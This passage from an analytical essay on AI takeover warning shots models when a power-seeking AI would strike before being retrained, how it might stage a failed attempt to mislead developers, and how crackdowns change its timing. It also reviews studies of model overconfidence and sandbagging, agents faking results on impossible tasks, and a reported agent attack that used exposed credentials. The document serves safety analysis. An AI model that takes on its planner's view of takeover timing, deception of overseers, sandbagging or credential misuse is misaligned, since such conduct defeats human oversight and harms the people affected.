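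Which of them is right may depend on how visible the damage is. In 2015, hackers cut off electricity to about 230,000 Ukrainians for a few hours, and few people outside the security community remember it. In 2021, criminals attacked the billing systems of Colonial Pipeline, an American fuel company, but not the pipeline's controls. The company shut down the pipeline as a precaution, drivers queued for petrol, and the White House got involved. The public might therefore learn very little from an overconfident AI's attempt if it was technically impressive but invisible to them.

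### Attempts that people misread

The first AI to attempt a takeover is likely to be a poor judge of its chances, and its attempt might be so inept that engineers treat it as a bug. In titotal's illustrative story, the first AIs to escape onto the internet are so inept that people dismiss them as a new kind of malware. Deadlier attacks follow, and then a global treaty. But a company could also train the behaviour away without fixing its cause, as Barak's co-author expects.

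This problem is partly unavoidable, because people have to infer from an incident that a larger danger exists. Those who already expect AIs to seek power will take it as confirmation, while others will see a fault that someone has fixed. To persuade the second group, investigators would need evidence of what the AI was trying to achieve, such as records of its reasoning from before the attempt.

Yudkowsky and Soares doubt that AI companies could learn enough from a failure even if they took it seriously. When a fire killed the crew of Apollo 1 in 1967, NASA traced the probable cause to worn insulation on a wire near a leaky cooling pipe, and six of the seven later missions that set out to land on the Moon succeeded. NASA understood every part of its spacecraft. Nobody understands the inside of an AI that well, so when one misbehaves, companies tend to retrain it until the bad behaviour becomes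 rare.

An AI could also stage a failed takeover attempt. It might let a useless safety technique stop it, so that developers would trust the technique with more powerful models. Or it might already have copied itself elsewhere and want to scare governments into halting rival AI projects while it carried on planning. Either trick would require the AI to predict quite accurately how people would react. An overconfident AI would probably do this badly, so the trick is more plausible from a capable AI pretending to be overconfident.

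Developers could guard against the first trick by testing the technique on other models, or in situations where the AI has no reason to expect a test. Ruling out the second would be much harder, because investigators would have to show that no other copy existed.

### Damage, imitation and haste

A failed attempt could do terrible harm. titotal notes that many would-be conquerors failed to take over the world but still killed a great many people. The harm could also prevent a useful response. *Warning shots for AI existential risk* gives the example of a severe pandemic that AI helped to cause, which might leave governments too busy to regulate AI while companies continued to develop it. Investigators might not discover the AI's role, just as they have not settled the origin of COVID-19.

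Other AIs would learn from the failure as well. One that had overestimated its chances by 20 percentage points might realise that human defences were better than it had thought and wait until it was stronger. A well-publicised failure could therefore prevent the next few premature attempts and leave people facing an AI that had studied the first AI's mistakes.

titotal suggests that one attack could instead trigger more immediately, because the remaining hostile AIs would expect a crackdown. In titotal's story, several dozen apparently well-behaved AIs rebel as soon as the first attack makes the news. Dozens of people die, but humans find and shut down all of these AIs. This outcome depends on every one of them being too weak to win.

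The model of waiting shows how a crackdown could go wrong. An accurate AI with a 2% daily risk of losing its opportunity plans to attack on day 50. Suppose another AI attacks and fails on day 30, and the crackdown raises the daily risk to 5%. At that risk, the best day to attack would have been day 20, so the accurate AI attacks at once, with a 30% chance of success. Without the crackdown, it would have kept waiting, and its overall chance of taking over would have been about 34%. The crackdown barely reduces the danger from this AI, and people lose the 20 days they would otherwise have had before it attacked.

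A crackdown that also improves security works much better. Suppose new defences cut the AI's chance of success on day 30 from 30% to 10%. If the AI notices, it will wait another ten days, and its overall chance of taking over falls to about 12%. If it doesn't notice, it attacks immediately, with a 10% chance of success. Measures that make an attack less likely to succeed should therefore come before, or at least together with, measures that threaten the AIs with discovery.

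People could do this quickly only if they had prepared. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Q&A* on a loss-of-control warning shot presents a framework for tracking early signs and reporting them to policymakers before the point of no return. Elmore's *The myth of AI warning shots as cavalry* argues that a warning works on people who already know what kind of event would prove the danger real, and that it has to point to an obvious next step. Developers could decide in advance which permissions to withdraw from their other AIs after a failed takeover attempt, then withdraw them before the news reached those AIs.

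## The view that an AI able to win will judge its chances well

The early failure that titotal expects requires an AI that is capable enough to attempt a takeover but forecasts so poorly that it tries too soon. Some people doubt that such an AI will exist, because they think an AI able to defeat humanity will also be able to tell when it can. The objective and subjective thresholds would then nearly coincide, and the first takeover attempt that anyone sees would probably succeed.

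### Good planners and good forecasters

To plan a takeover, an AI would have to predict whether a break-in would work, how soon the company would notice and what governments would do next. It would use these predictions both to choose between plans and to estimate its overall chance of success. If the predictions were bad enough to make it wildly overconfident, its plans would be bad too, and it wouldn't be much of a threat.

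Choosing a good plan and judging whether it will work are probably connected skills, but choosing is easier. To choose well, an AI only has to rank its options correctly. Suppose its best plan has five independent steps, each with a 90% chance of working, so the whole plan has a 59% chance. If the AI thinks each step has a 98% chance, it will estimate the plan's chance at 90%. As long as it overrates every plan to a similar degree, it will still pick the best one.

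The argument also hardly applies to the AIs that would make premature attempts, because by definition they aren't able to win yet. However badly it forecasts, an AI with a 95% chance of success can overestimate it by at most five percentage points, while one with a 30% chance can overestimate it by up to 70. The good judgement of AIs past the objective threshold is therefore mainly a reason to doubt that their capability will go unrecognised for long.

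Even that conclusion assumes that AIs become able to win by getting smarter. If a government put an AI in charge of its military networks, the AI's actual chance of winning might rise from 30% to 60% without any improvement in its judgement.

Good judgement would rule out premature attempts only if it arrived well before the ability to win. Some people expect any AI with more than about a 5% chance of taking over to be quite rational, even if weaker AIs are reckless. If such an AI were still bad at weighing the interests of its future self, this would distort how high a chance of success it requires before acting, not its estimate of that chance. It might know that its chance is 30% today and will be 60% in a month, and attack today anyway.

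Accepting the 5% figure also means granting much of titotal's argument. Reckless attempts by AIs below that level would fail at least 19 times in 20, so people might still get several failures to learn from, if they didn't mistake the attempts for ordinary malware.

An AI might also understand everyone except itself. For example, it could predict how each government would respond to a blackout but overlook that the blackout would cut power to the computers it runs on.

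### Which ability comes first

Whether AIs attempt a takeover too early may depend on the order in which they become able to take over, deceive people, and judge whether a takeover would work. If the ability to take over comes last, AIs will keep quiet until they are likely to succeed. This could happen even if all three abilities improve gradually.

Sailors planning a mutiny are in a similar position to an AI considering a takeover. They hide their plan from the captain until enough of the crew supports it, so he may get no warning even though support grew slowly. Mutineers sometimes misjudge their support, as do people who plan coups.

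In the running example, whether the AI tries too early depends on how quickly its error shrinks. Suppose it overestimates its chance by 40 percentage points on day 0 and won't try until its estimate reaches 60%. If its error shrinks by one point a day, it becomes accurate on day 40 and tries on day 60, when its actual chance is 60%. If its error shrinks by only half a point a day, its estimate reaches 60% on day 40, when its actual chance is 40%. The actual chance and the estimate change gradually in both cases, but only the second AI tries too early.

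### What AIs can already forecast

AIs have recently become much better at forecasting world events. In February, the forecasting platform Metaculus (2026) reported that humans still outperformed AI models and projected that AIs could overtake its professional forecasters by mid-2027. On 5 September, an AI won the seasonal Metaculus Cup for the first time. Other AIs came second and fifth among hundreds of entrants, according to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*.

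The same article reports a July analysis by the Forecasting Research Institute, which found that AIs now forecast as well as superforecasters, the people with the best forecasting records. A 2015 study found that superforecasters looking 300 days ahead could tell which events would happen and which wouldn't as reliably as ordinary forecasters looking 60 days ahead.

The Cup result is weaker evidence than it sounds. Each season has only about fifty questions, as Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* explains, so luck plays a part in who comes first. Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), written by a forecaster who works with an AI forecasting company, compares earlier tournament successes to exhibition results and says that AI forecasters are sometimes overconfident in their reasoning and sometimes misapply probability. Still, a year earlier its author thought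 AIs couldn't compete with the best humans on social and political questions, and now thinks they are close.

If AIs can forecast elections and wars this well, they may soon be able to predict much of what people would do during a takeover attempt. This supports the view that good judgement will come first. But an AI considering a takeover has to predict what would happen if it acted, which is a different kind of problem.

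Forecasters call a question conditional if it has the form "if A happens, will B happen?" Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* reports that AIs did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones when the Forecasting Research Institute tested them about a year earlier. The experts interviewed for the article expected gradual improvement and thought AIs were still worse at these questions than the top superforecasters.

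The success of a takeover would also depend heavily on the AI's own abilities, including some it had never used, whereas an election result doesn't depend on what the forecaster can do. An AI could predict a government's response to a cyberattack perfectly and still be wrong about whether it could carry out the attack.

Developers can also have a forecasting system practice on past events. They can wipe its memory, give it only the information available before an event, and ask it to forecast the event again. They can repeat this with different instructions until its forecasts improve. Neither they nor the AI can do this with takeovers, because there haven't been any.

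An AI can also use a record of its past forecasts to correct its confidence. *AI forecasting in 2026*, a review of eleven analyses, describes a claim that a language model beat the human crowd on 177 past Metaculus questions. The comparison used the Brier score, the average squared gap between each forecast and the outcome, so lower is better. After the researchers applied a statistical correction to the model's probabilities, it scored 0.0934 and the crowd scored 0.0952. Without the correction, the model scored 0.0999, worse than the crowd. A similar correction for takeover estimates would need a record of takeover attempts.

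Another reason the review gives for distrusting such comparisons is that information about the answers can leak into tests on past questions. Live tournaments avoid this problem, but they still give entrants the questions to forecast. An AI planning a takeover would have to think of everything that could go wrong, and a danger it never considered wouldn't lower its estimate of its chances. This may become less of an obstacle. According to Hürriyet Daily News' *Startups are betting on AI to predict the future*, the founder of one forecasting company says the most advanced systems can already write their own questions about the future.

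### Two meanings of "sordid stumble"

People who think AIs will judge their chances well sometimes deny that there will be any "sordid stumbles", by which they mean failed takeover attempts before a successful one. Baum, Barrett and Yampolskiy (2017) coined the phrase with a different meaning in *Modeling and Interpreting Expert Disagreement About Artificial Superintelligence*. They used it for Goertzel's view, which he hadn't named, that an AI with bad values will reveal them before it learns to deceive people about them.

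An AI can stumble in this sense without attempting a takeover or even thinking about one. A cleaning robot that sweeps dust under the rug while its owner watches has done so, and AIs that lied and tried to escape in experiments arguably have too.

Goertzel's optimism was mostly about values. In *Infusing Advanced AGIs with Human-Like Value Systems*, he proposed that an AI taught human values through experience as it approaches human intelligence would probably adopt them genuinely. In *Superintelligence* (2015), his review of Bostrom's book of the same name, he accepted that nobody could rule out a treacherous turn but saw no reason to think it especially likely. He suggested studying weaker AIs to find out what makes such a turn more or less likely.

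Clumsy lies from AIs don't show that clumsy takeover attempts will follow. An AI could lie badly long before it had any chance of taking over, or lie very well and still misjudge its strength. Developers who catch the bad liars and retrain them may also be left with AIs that are better at hiding and waiting. Those AIs wouldn't necessarily estimate their chances more accurately, but they would hold out for better odds before acting, which would reduce the number of clumsy attempts people see in much the same way.

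Some AIs might never go through a clumsy stage. Suppose a company trains a news feed to show stories that readers rate as unbiased. The system might learn that one obviously slanted story makes the others look fair by comparison. It would then manipulate readers without ever having told a lie they could catch, and it could get better at this just by pursuing higher ratings. Developers might still detect the manipulation by testing the system on simulated readers whose reactions they can examine, which is close to what Goertzel proposed.

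### The range between harmless and unstoppable

Even if AIs misjudge their chances, they may not have time to act on the mistake. Some people expect only a narrow range of ability between an AI too weak to frighten anyone and one too strong to fail. They also think an AI within this range would probably realise that it could still fail, and wait.

How narrow the range of ability is depends on what would frighten people. An AI about as clever as a very good politician might seize one small country before other countries stopped it. Killing many people takes even less ability. So AIs across a wide range of ability might be able to do alarming damage, even if only those in a narrow range had a middling chance of ruling the world.

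People who defend the narrow range sometimes exaggerate how quickly AIs go from being able to do a task at all to far surpassing humans at it. Chess programs played against people for decades before one beat the world champion in a match in 1997. AIs have improved faster at forecasting, but *Tetlock Among the Machines* reports that they still took about a year to go from clearly worse than the best humans to close competitors. In a year, companies can release several new models, any of which could be overconfident.

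In the running example, an AI spends 90 days between a 5% and a 95% chance of success. If progress were five times as fast, it would spend 18 days in that range. Suppose an AI in this range has a 0.1% chance each day of attacking because of a mistaken estimate. Over 18 days, the chance of such an attack is about 2% for a single AI. For a hundred AIs making independent mistakes, the chance of at least one such attack is about 83%.

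Rapid progress is therefore a strong reason to expect no premature attempt if there are only a few AIs, or if they all make the same mistakes, but a much weaker one if there are many AIs that make different mistakes. If a single new model raises the chance of winning from almost nothing to near certainty, the number of AIs doesn't matter, because none of them ever has a chance in between.

Fast progress could also make an AI's estimate of its chances outdated. A new model that judged itself by what earlier models could do might greatly underestimate them. People wouldn't see a failed attempt from it, but the two thresholds would still differ, at least until it learned what it could do.

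### Leaving a margin for error

An AI that forecasts badly might also know this and wait until its estimate is well above the chance it needs. The AI that overestimates its chance by 20 points tries on day 40 if it requires an estimate of 60%. If it suspects the error and requires 80% instead, it tries on day 60, as an accurate AI that requires 60% would.

An AI with a bar of b% that overestimates its chance of winning by e points tries when its actual chance is (b − e)%. This is before the objective threshold of 50% only if e is greater than b − 50. With a bar of 60%, the AI can therefore overestimate its chance by up to 10 points without trying before the threshold. With a bar of 80% it can overestimate by up to 30 points, and with a bar of 99% by up to 49.

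This rule assumes that the AI adds the same number of points to every estimate, but it might err in another way, such as by multiplying its odds (its chance of success divided by its chance of failure). The table shows the AI's actual chance of success when it tries.

| How the AI overestimates | Bar of 60% | Bar of 80% | Bar of 99% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adds 20 points to its chance | 40% | 60% | 79% |
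| Adds 55 points to its chance | 5% | 25% | 44% |
| Multiplies its chance by 3.5 | 17% | 23% | 28% |
| Multiplies its odds by 12 | 11% | 25% | 89% |

Any of the last three errors could turn a 22% success rate into a prediction of about 77%, as with the coding agents that Kaddour and colleagues studied. If the AI attacks once it predicts an 80% chance of success, its actual chance is nearly the same whichever of these errors it makes. But if it waits until it predicts 99%, as in one version of the example from the discussion under Barak's post, its actual chance could be anywhere from 28% to 89%, depending on the error. A very cautious AI might still attack far too early, and it can't choose the right margin without knowing which kind of error it makes.

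Uncertainty isn't always a reason to leave a margin. Suppose an AI thinks its chance of winning is equally likely to be 40% or 80%. Its overall estimate is 60%, and an attempt is worth the same to it as if it knew the chance was 60%. A margin makes sense if the AI expects to learn more by waiting, or if it suspects its estimates are usually too high.

An AI that compares many plans will tend to choose one whose chances it has overestimated, a form of the winner's curse. Suppose ten plans each have a 40% chance of success, and the AI's estimates have independent errors with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points. On average, the best-looking plan will appear to have a 55% chance. With a hundred such plans, it will appear to have a 65% chance. An AI that understood this would lower its estimate before deciding whether to act.

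The risk of being retrained or replaced limits how long an AI can wait to guard against overestimating its chance of success. In the model of waiting, an accurate AI with a 2% daily risk of losing its opportunity does best to try on day 50. If it waits until day 80 in case it has overestimated, its overall chance of taking over falls by about an eighth, from 18% to 16%. With a 5% daily risk, the best day is day 20, and the same 30-day delay cuts its overall chance by nearly half, from 7% to 4%.

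A smaller margin can still help an AI in a hurry. If the second AI overestimates its chance by 20 points, it will attack on day 0 and lose. If it holds out for an extra 20 points, it will attack on day 20, the best day available to it. The margin offsets the overestimate, but the AI is still in a hurry and attacks with only a 20% chance of winning, so people will probably still see a failed attempt.

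The AI also has to choose its margin for error using the same flawed judgement. If it wants a 60% chance of success and overestimates its chances by 20 points, but thinks its error is at most five, it will wait until its estimate reaches 65% and try when its actual chance is 45%. Its record on ordinary tasks might give it a better idea of its error, since it can at least find out whether it succeeded at those.

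## How well AI systems predict their own success on tasks

Researchers can check an AI's estimate of its chances on an ordinary task by letting it try the task. Several teams have done this since 2025, mostly with coding and web research. The AI systems usually overestimated their chances, but the size and sometimes the direction of the error depended on when and how the researchers asked.

### Calibration and discrimination

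An AI's estimates are well calibrated if it succeeds about as often as it predicts. For example, it should complete about 70 of every 100 tasks that it gives itself a 70% chance of completing. Its estimates discriminate well if it gives higher chances to the tasks it will complete than to the tasks it will fail, even if its estimates are too high or too low overall.

Suppose three AIs attempt the same four tasks, A to D. All of them complete A and B and fail C and D, but they gave different estimates of their chances of success beforehand.

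| AI | A (success) | B (success) | C (failure) | D (failure) | Average estimate | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 95% | 90% | 85% | 80% | 87.5% | 1 |
| Y | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% | 0.5 |
| Z | 90% | 60% | 70% | 20% | 60% | 0.75 |

The last column gives the usual measure of discrimination, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC). This is the probability that a randomly chosen success had a higher estimate than a randomly chosen failure, with a tie counting as half. A score of 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect. Of the four pairs of a success and a failure here, X orders all correctly, Y ties on all, and Z orders three correctly but wrongly rates C above B.

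X is overconfident by 37.5 percentage points on average, while Y's average estimate is correct. X's estimates are still more useful, because Y's don't show which tasks to attempt, and shifting them all by the same amount wouldn't change that. If X learned the size of its error and subtracted 37.5 points from every estimate, its estimates would be above 50% for exactly the tasks it can do.

### Predictions made in advance

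Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, ran three experiments on models up to GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. In the simplest experiment, they showed models from the Llama, GPT and Claude families 1,140 short Python tasks. They asked each model to estimate its chance of solving each task in one attempt, without solving it, and warned that failing after predicting success would be a very serious mistake. Separately, they had each model attempt every task. They turned off the hidden reasoning that newer models do before answering, so that a model couldn't solve the task before giving its estimate.

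Every model predicted a higher success rate than it achieved, but most were still better than chance at predicting which tasks they would solve. More capable Claude models were less overconfident and better at separating the tasks they would solve from those they wouldn't (a higher AUROC). The GPT and Llama models showed neither trend. Claude's AUROC started low, though, and most Claude models had a lower AUROC than several of the GPT and Llama models.

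A fall in overconfidence doesn't necessarily mean better self-knowledge. A model that predicts a 90% chance of success on every task is overconfident by 50 percentage points if it solves 40% of tasks, but by only 20 if it solves 70%. Its AUROC is 0.5 in both cases, because its predictions don't distinguish the tasks it solves from the ones it fails. The rise in AUROC is therefore stronger evidence that newer Claude models were better at predicting their own success.

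People are often overconfident too. Barkan and colleagues had no human results for their coding tasks, but they cite a study using trivia and hand-drawn pictures in which language models distinguished their correct answers from their incorrect ones about as well as people did, or better.

### Nine contracts

In the second experiment, each model was offered nine coding contracts, one at a time. For each contract, the model stated its chance of success and then accepted or declined. If it accepted, it earned one dollar for correct code and lost one dollar for incorrect code. It received the result straight away and could look back at all its earlier contracts.

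Barkan and colleagues built the sequences from 271 tasks that all their models could solve and 193 that none could. Each sequence had nine tasks, and the researchers used each of the 512 (2⁹) possible arrangements of solvable and unsolvable tasks once. GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 came out later, so the researchers replaced the tasks that didn't fit those two models. Every model could therefore fulfil exactly half of the contracts it faced, however capable it was.

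This gives a simple model of an AI trying to acquire resources when failure is costly. If it accepts a fraction a of the contracts it can fulfil and a fraction b of those it can't, its average profit per contract is

(a − b) / 2 dollars.

An AI earns nothing if it accepts every contract or declines every contract. If it judged perfectly which ones it could fulfil, it would earn 50 cents per contract. An AI that accepts 90% of the contracts it can fulfil and 80% of the others earns 5 cents per contract, and one that accepts 70% and 30% earns 20 cents.

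Several models became more selective as they gained experience. By the fifth contract, Claude Sonnet 3.5 was accepting contracts about half the time, as a perfect judge would. The Claude Sonnet models and GPT-4.5 were much more profitable on the ninth contract than on the first. GPT-4.1 hardly changed and roughly broke even. More capable models tended to learn more from experience, but Claude Opus 4 did worse than every Sonnet model.

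The models that made more money did so mainly by accepting fewer tasks, and had improved only slightly at telling solvable tasks from unsolvable ones. In the earlier example, if AI X accepts any task with an estimate above 50%, it takes all four and breaks even. If it raises that threshold to 88%, it takes only A and B and earns two dollars, even though its estimates are the same.

No model got rid of its overconfidence. After eight contracts, every one of them still predicted success more than half the time.

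### Whether choices follow the stated estimates

A model might state one probability of success and act on another. To test this, Barkan and colleagues looked for a threshold of stated probability above which each model accepted contracts and below which it declined them. They let the threshold vary with how much money the model had made so far. This threshold correctly predicted nearly all of the choices, so the models behaved roughly like rational agents with bad information about themselves.

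The height of the bar shows how heavily a model weighs losses against gains. Suppose a model has made nothing so far and has a bar of 70%. If breaking even is worth 0 to it and being a dollar ahead is worth 1, then a 70% chance of gaining a dollar and a 30% chance of losing one must together be worth 0, so being a dollar behind is worth about −2.3. A model that maximized average profit would have a bar of 50% and value the same loss at −1.

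All of the models were risk-averse in this sense. This explains how Claude Sonnet 3.5 could accept far fewer contracts when its estimates had fallen only a little. If many estimates are just above the threshold for accepting a contract, a small drop puts them below it.

Some of this caution may have come from the instructions, which told the models to decline any contract they weren't confident about. The models may also have distrusted their own stated estimates. A model that has just failed three times might still state an 80% chance of success but decline because the estimate that guides its choices, q, is lower and more accurate. Its choices would look exactly like those of a model that relies on the 80% and dislikes losing.

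The models also gave their estimate and then their decision in a single reply, so they may have chosen partly to be consistent with the number they had just written.

Overconfidence would also make it harder for a model to sandbag, or deliberately score below its ability on a test. Suppose a model wants to score 50% and thinks it could score 90%, but could only score 60%. To reach its target, it tries its best on five-ninths of the questions and deliberately answers the rest wrong, so it scores 33%. Barkan and colleagues think that current models would miss their target by enough for evaluators to notice.

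### Estimates during long tasks

An AI can revise its estimate of success during a long task. In their third experiment, Barkan and colleagues gave ten OpenAI and Claude models 499 real software problems from the SWE-bench Verified collection. A model could make up to 70 tool calls, such as running a command, and after each one it estimated its chance of solving the problem.

As the models learned more about each problem, only GPT-4o, the weakest in the experiment, became much less overconfident. The Claude Sonnet models became more overconfident, although the researchers had expected the estimates to improve. At first the Sonnet models got better at distinguishing the problems they would solve from those they wouldn't, because their confidence rose quickly on the ones they would solve. Then it slowly rose on the others too, and they ended up worse at telling the two apart than they had been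 at the start. Models that used extended reasoning did no better than the rest.

Kaddour and colleagues used 100 harder problems from a collection called SWE-bench Pro. The solutions change an average of 107 lines of code across about four files. One agent did the work, and a separate agent running on the same model estimated the first agent's chance of success. The second agent could read the code but not run it. The table shows its average estimates at different stages.

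| Model | Actual success | Before the work | 25% through | 50% through | 75% through | After the work | After looking for faults |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 35% | 70% | 67% | 63% | 47% | 73% | 61% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 22% | 99% | 87% | 80% | 67% | 77% | 62% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 27% | 64% | 58% | 37% | 17% | 61% | 47% |

The study's main figures compare actual success rates with estimates made after the work was finished. Gemini, for example, estimated 77% against an actual 22%. Its advance estimates were even further off, averaging 99%, which left almost no room to rate one task above another.

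All three models became less confident as they worked, but their confidence fell by nearly the same amount whether or not the work went on to succeed, so the drop is little evidence that they were becoming more realistic. Claude's confidence fell slightly more on the tasks that succeeded, though it should have fallen more on the ones that failed. Three-quarters of the way through, Claude was underconfident by 10 points. An agent running on the same model was overconfident by 34 points when it reviewed the finished work.

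Barkan and colleagues saw the opposite in the Sonnet models, which grew more confident as they worked. The difference may come from the set-up as much as from the models. The Sonnet models judged their own progress, while Kaddour and colleagues had a separate agent read an unfinished record and told it to consider whether there were signs of confusion. Unfinished work probably looks worse to an outsider than to the model doing it.

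Seeing the finished work didn't help the reviewers tell successes from failures. AUROC was 0.62 for GPT, 0.53 for Gemini and 0.64 for Claude before the work, and 0.58, 0.51 and 0.55 afterwards. With only 100 tasks, these small drops could be chance, but the lack of improvement is surprising. In one case, an agent that had read only the problem gave a 45% chance of success and named the main risk, which was that the solution needed an exact setting that would be hard to find without outside documentation. After the work, the reviewing agent saw a plausible solution and gave it an 82% chance, but the solution failed.

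Some of the measured overconfidence may come from flawed tests, because a benchmark that rejects some correct solutions makes a model look more overconfident than it is. But flawed tests couldn't easily account for gaps of 34 to 55 points, and they wouldn't explain why the same model's estimates vary so much from one stage to another.

### Why early estimates can be uninformative

Early confidence is also a poor guide to success in web research. In *Last Step Matters* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2026), five publicly downloadable models searched the web for answers to difficult questions and stated their confidence at every step. The average AUROC of their confidence was about 0.60 halfway through, still below 0.70 when the work was 90% complete, and 0.85 at the end.

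A model's confidence early in a search was a poor guide to whether it would find the answer, and much of the reason seems to be that the models often changed direction. One question asked for a headmaster who had taught a future Nobel laureate and later became an ambassador. The model searched for headmasters who became ambassadors, then for headmasters whose students won Nobel prizes, and found the right man only when it combined the two. On one set of questions, 87% of attempts included at least one such change, and the average attempt had between eight and nine.

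Early estimates were more informative in command-line work, where an agent switches direction less often because its actions change files and limit what it can do next. For the three models that Li and colleagues tested on these tasks, AUROC at the halfway point was between 0.66 and 0.78.

Confidence at the end of a task distinguished successes from failures well but was still poorly calibrated. In the web research tasks, average confidence was 77% halfway through and 65% at the end, while only about 31% of attempts succeeded. The ranking was still good enough to be useful, because restarting a task when final confidence was low gave more correct answers for the same amount of work than interrupting the agent whenever its confidence dipped.

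An AUROC of 0.85 at the end is also much higher than the 0.51 to 0.58 that Kaddour and colleagues found for reviews of finished code. This may be because an agent doing web research can check a candidate answer against each part of the question, while the code reviewers couldn't run the code they were judging.

### Asking for faults

Kaddour and colleagues also tried telling the reviewing agent to look for bugs before giving its estimate. In one case, a one-line change looked sensible but failed. An ordinary reviewer had given it an 85% chance of success, while the reviewer looking for bugs gave it 25% after noticing that another part of the program would still leave out the new information.

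This instruction lowered the average estimates by 12 to 15 points, but they were still at least 20 points too high. For GPT-5.2-Codex, the improvement came from general pessimism rather than from finding real faults, since its estimates fell by 11 points on work that succeeded and 12 points on work that failed. A standard statistical correction fitted to the results would have calibrated that model's estimates far better.

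For the other two models, estimates fell more on work that failed than on work that succeeded. Gemini's fell by 18 points compared with 5, and Claude's by 16 compared with 8. This suggests that these models did find real faults, but again the sample is too small to be sure.

Looking for faults also made the models disagree more. In their estimates before the work, all three models predicted the same outcome for 87% of the tasks, but only 13% of those shared predictions were right. Presumably, all three were usually predicting success, so they were mostly overconfident about the same tasks. When they looked for faults, they agreed on only 44% of the tasks, but 38% of the shared predictions were right.

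### Recognising an impossible task

An agent may also face a task that nobody could complete. Chen, Hayashi and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Self-Awareness*, altered ordinary computer tasks to make them impossible or contradictory. For example, they asked an agent to recover eleven records when only five had ever existed. They tested GPT-5.5, a model from April 2026, on these tasks.

GPT-5.5 identified the obstacle in 54 of 64 altered tasks (84%) but responded properly in only 26 (41%). To respond properly, it had to stop, give the right reason and not fake a result. The strict scoring may explain some of the gap, because an agent that stopped but gave the wrong reason got no credit.

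Even so, the model's actions followed its judgement much less closely here than in the contracts experiment. There, the model had to answer yes or no right next to its estimate, while in these tasks the agent had to decide for itself to stop a job it had already started. The agents did worst when the obstacle became apparent only after they had begun.

Chen and colleagues mention a real case of the same problem. According to OpenAI's investigation of the 2026 attack by its agents on the AI company Hugging Face, one agent acknowledged that using some exposed credentials might be unauthorised, but the activity continued.

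The researchers improved the behaviour by changing the model's instructions and the software around it, without retraining it. Proper responses on the altered tasks rose from 45% to 94%, but the researchers had used those same tasks to select the changes. When they selected changes the same way for customer-service work and then tested the agent on new tasks, the rate of proper responses stayed at 25%, and the agent's success on possible tasks fell from 59% to 28%.

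### Confidence shown by choices

A language model is trained on a great deal of text in which people express confidence, so it could give a convincing percentage for how sure it is without using any information about itself. *Evidence for Limited Metacognition in LLMs* (Ackerman, ICLR 2026) therefore avoids asking for percentages. It instead borrows a method from research on animals, which can't say how sure they are but can choose to skip a trial.

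In Ackerman's game, a model is given a difficult question and either answers it or passes it to a simulated teammate. The model has already been shown how often the teammate is right, and the goal is to maximize the team's correct answers. A model that can predict which questions it would get wrong should pass those to the teammate.

The 17 models could predict to some extent whether they would answer a question correctly. After Ackerman allowed for surface clues to a question's difficulty, the correlation between the models' choices and measures of what they knew reached at most 0.3 to 0.5, where 1 would be perfect. The models also relied heavily on how hard a question looked, sometimes instead of on information about their own knowledge. Newer models did better, a statistically significant trend.

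An interim report on the same game, *Do frontier LLMs know what they know*, found that GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash answered too many questions themselves, while Grok 3 and Gemini 2.0 Flash passed on too many, as if underconfident. Yet Grok 3 was one of only five models whose choices tracked their knowledge on all four sets of questions. It could tell what it knew, but either set its threshold for answering too high or consistently underestimated itself.

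Ackerman also tested whether models can predict their own answers. Ackerman gave each model a question it had answered before, told it that its answer was wrong, and asked for a different one without showing it the original. To do this reliably, a model has to work out what it would have said. Only GPT-4.1, GPT-4o and GPT-4o Mini succeeded in a way that simpler strategies couldn't explain. Predicting its own answers seems to be a separate skill from judging its confidence, because GPT-4.1 was relatively poor at the teammate game.

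### Misjudging how long a task will take

Models are also bad at estimating how long tasks will take them. Garikaparthi (2026), in *Can LLMs Perceive Time?*, asked four models how many seconds they would need for each of 68 tasks, then timed them. GPT-5's typical estimate was about six times the actual time, and GPT-4o's was nearly four times. Two small open models, OLMo3-7B and Qwen3-8B, typically underestimated, and their estimates did not correlate significantly with the actual times.

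Models probably misjudge how long their own work will take because they have learned from text how long tasks take people. They have no clock while they work, and their speed depends on hardware they have no information about. In a test of eleven pairs of tasks where the one that seemed harder finished sooner, GPT-5 correctly predicted which would take longer only twice. That is worse than guessing, though eleven pairs is a very small test.

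The errors were larger in multi-step jobs such as building a web page or debugging a project. Time estimates made beforehand were off by a factor of five to ten. Afterwards, GPT-4o estimated that ten-minute jobs had taken 30 seconds. An agent could therefore correctly predict that it can do each step of a plan but badly misjudge when it will finish.

### Training an agent to predict failure

None of the models in these experiments had been trained specifically to predict their own success on the tasks. Hathidara (2026), in *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?*, tried such training on Qwen2.5-7B, a small model from 2024. The model attempted household chores in text-based games and stated at each step how likely it was to succeed in the end.

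The training rewarded accurate confidence as well as success. If c is the stated confidence and Y is 1 for success and 0 for failure, the main version of the confidence reward was

1 − (c − Y)².

This formula rewards honest estimates, because the average reward is highest when the predicted chance of success matches the real one. If the real chance is 30%, a prediction of 30% earns an average reward of 0.79, while a prediction of 80% earns 0.54.

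The model's average confidence fell from 48% before training to between 8% and 16% afterwards, depending on the version of the reward. Only about 6% of steps belonged to successful attempts, so this was a large improvement in calibration. But a model could achieve much of this improvement just by learning that it usually fails.

Discrimination improved less, with AUROC for the first three steps of each attempt rising from 0.69 to between 0.74 and 0.79. Hathidara looked at these early steps because failed attempts run longer, so late in a game a model could predict failure fairly well just by counting its steps.

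Hathidara then separated two skills that a single AUROC combines: predicting which tasks are too hard, and predicting which of several attempts at the same task will succeed. Nearly all of the improvement was in the first skill. In a second set of games, the model did get better at telling good attempts from bad ones, but only near the start.

Hathidara found that training for accurate confidence didn't make the agent worse at the games. A developer might therefore be able to improve self-prediction without giving up much else, if the result holds for larger models. A version twice the size, with 14 billion parameters, also improved, from 0.70 to 0.73.

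### Whether newer models predict themselves better

The studies cover different generations of models and disagree about whether self-prediction improves.

| Study | Newest models tested | Improvement with newer or more capable models |
|---|---|---|
| Ackerman | GPT-4.1, Grok 3, Gemini 2.5 Flash (about mid-2025) | Yes, in choosing which questions to answer |
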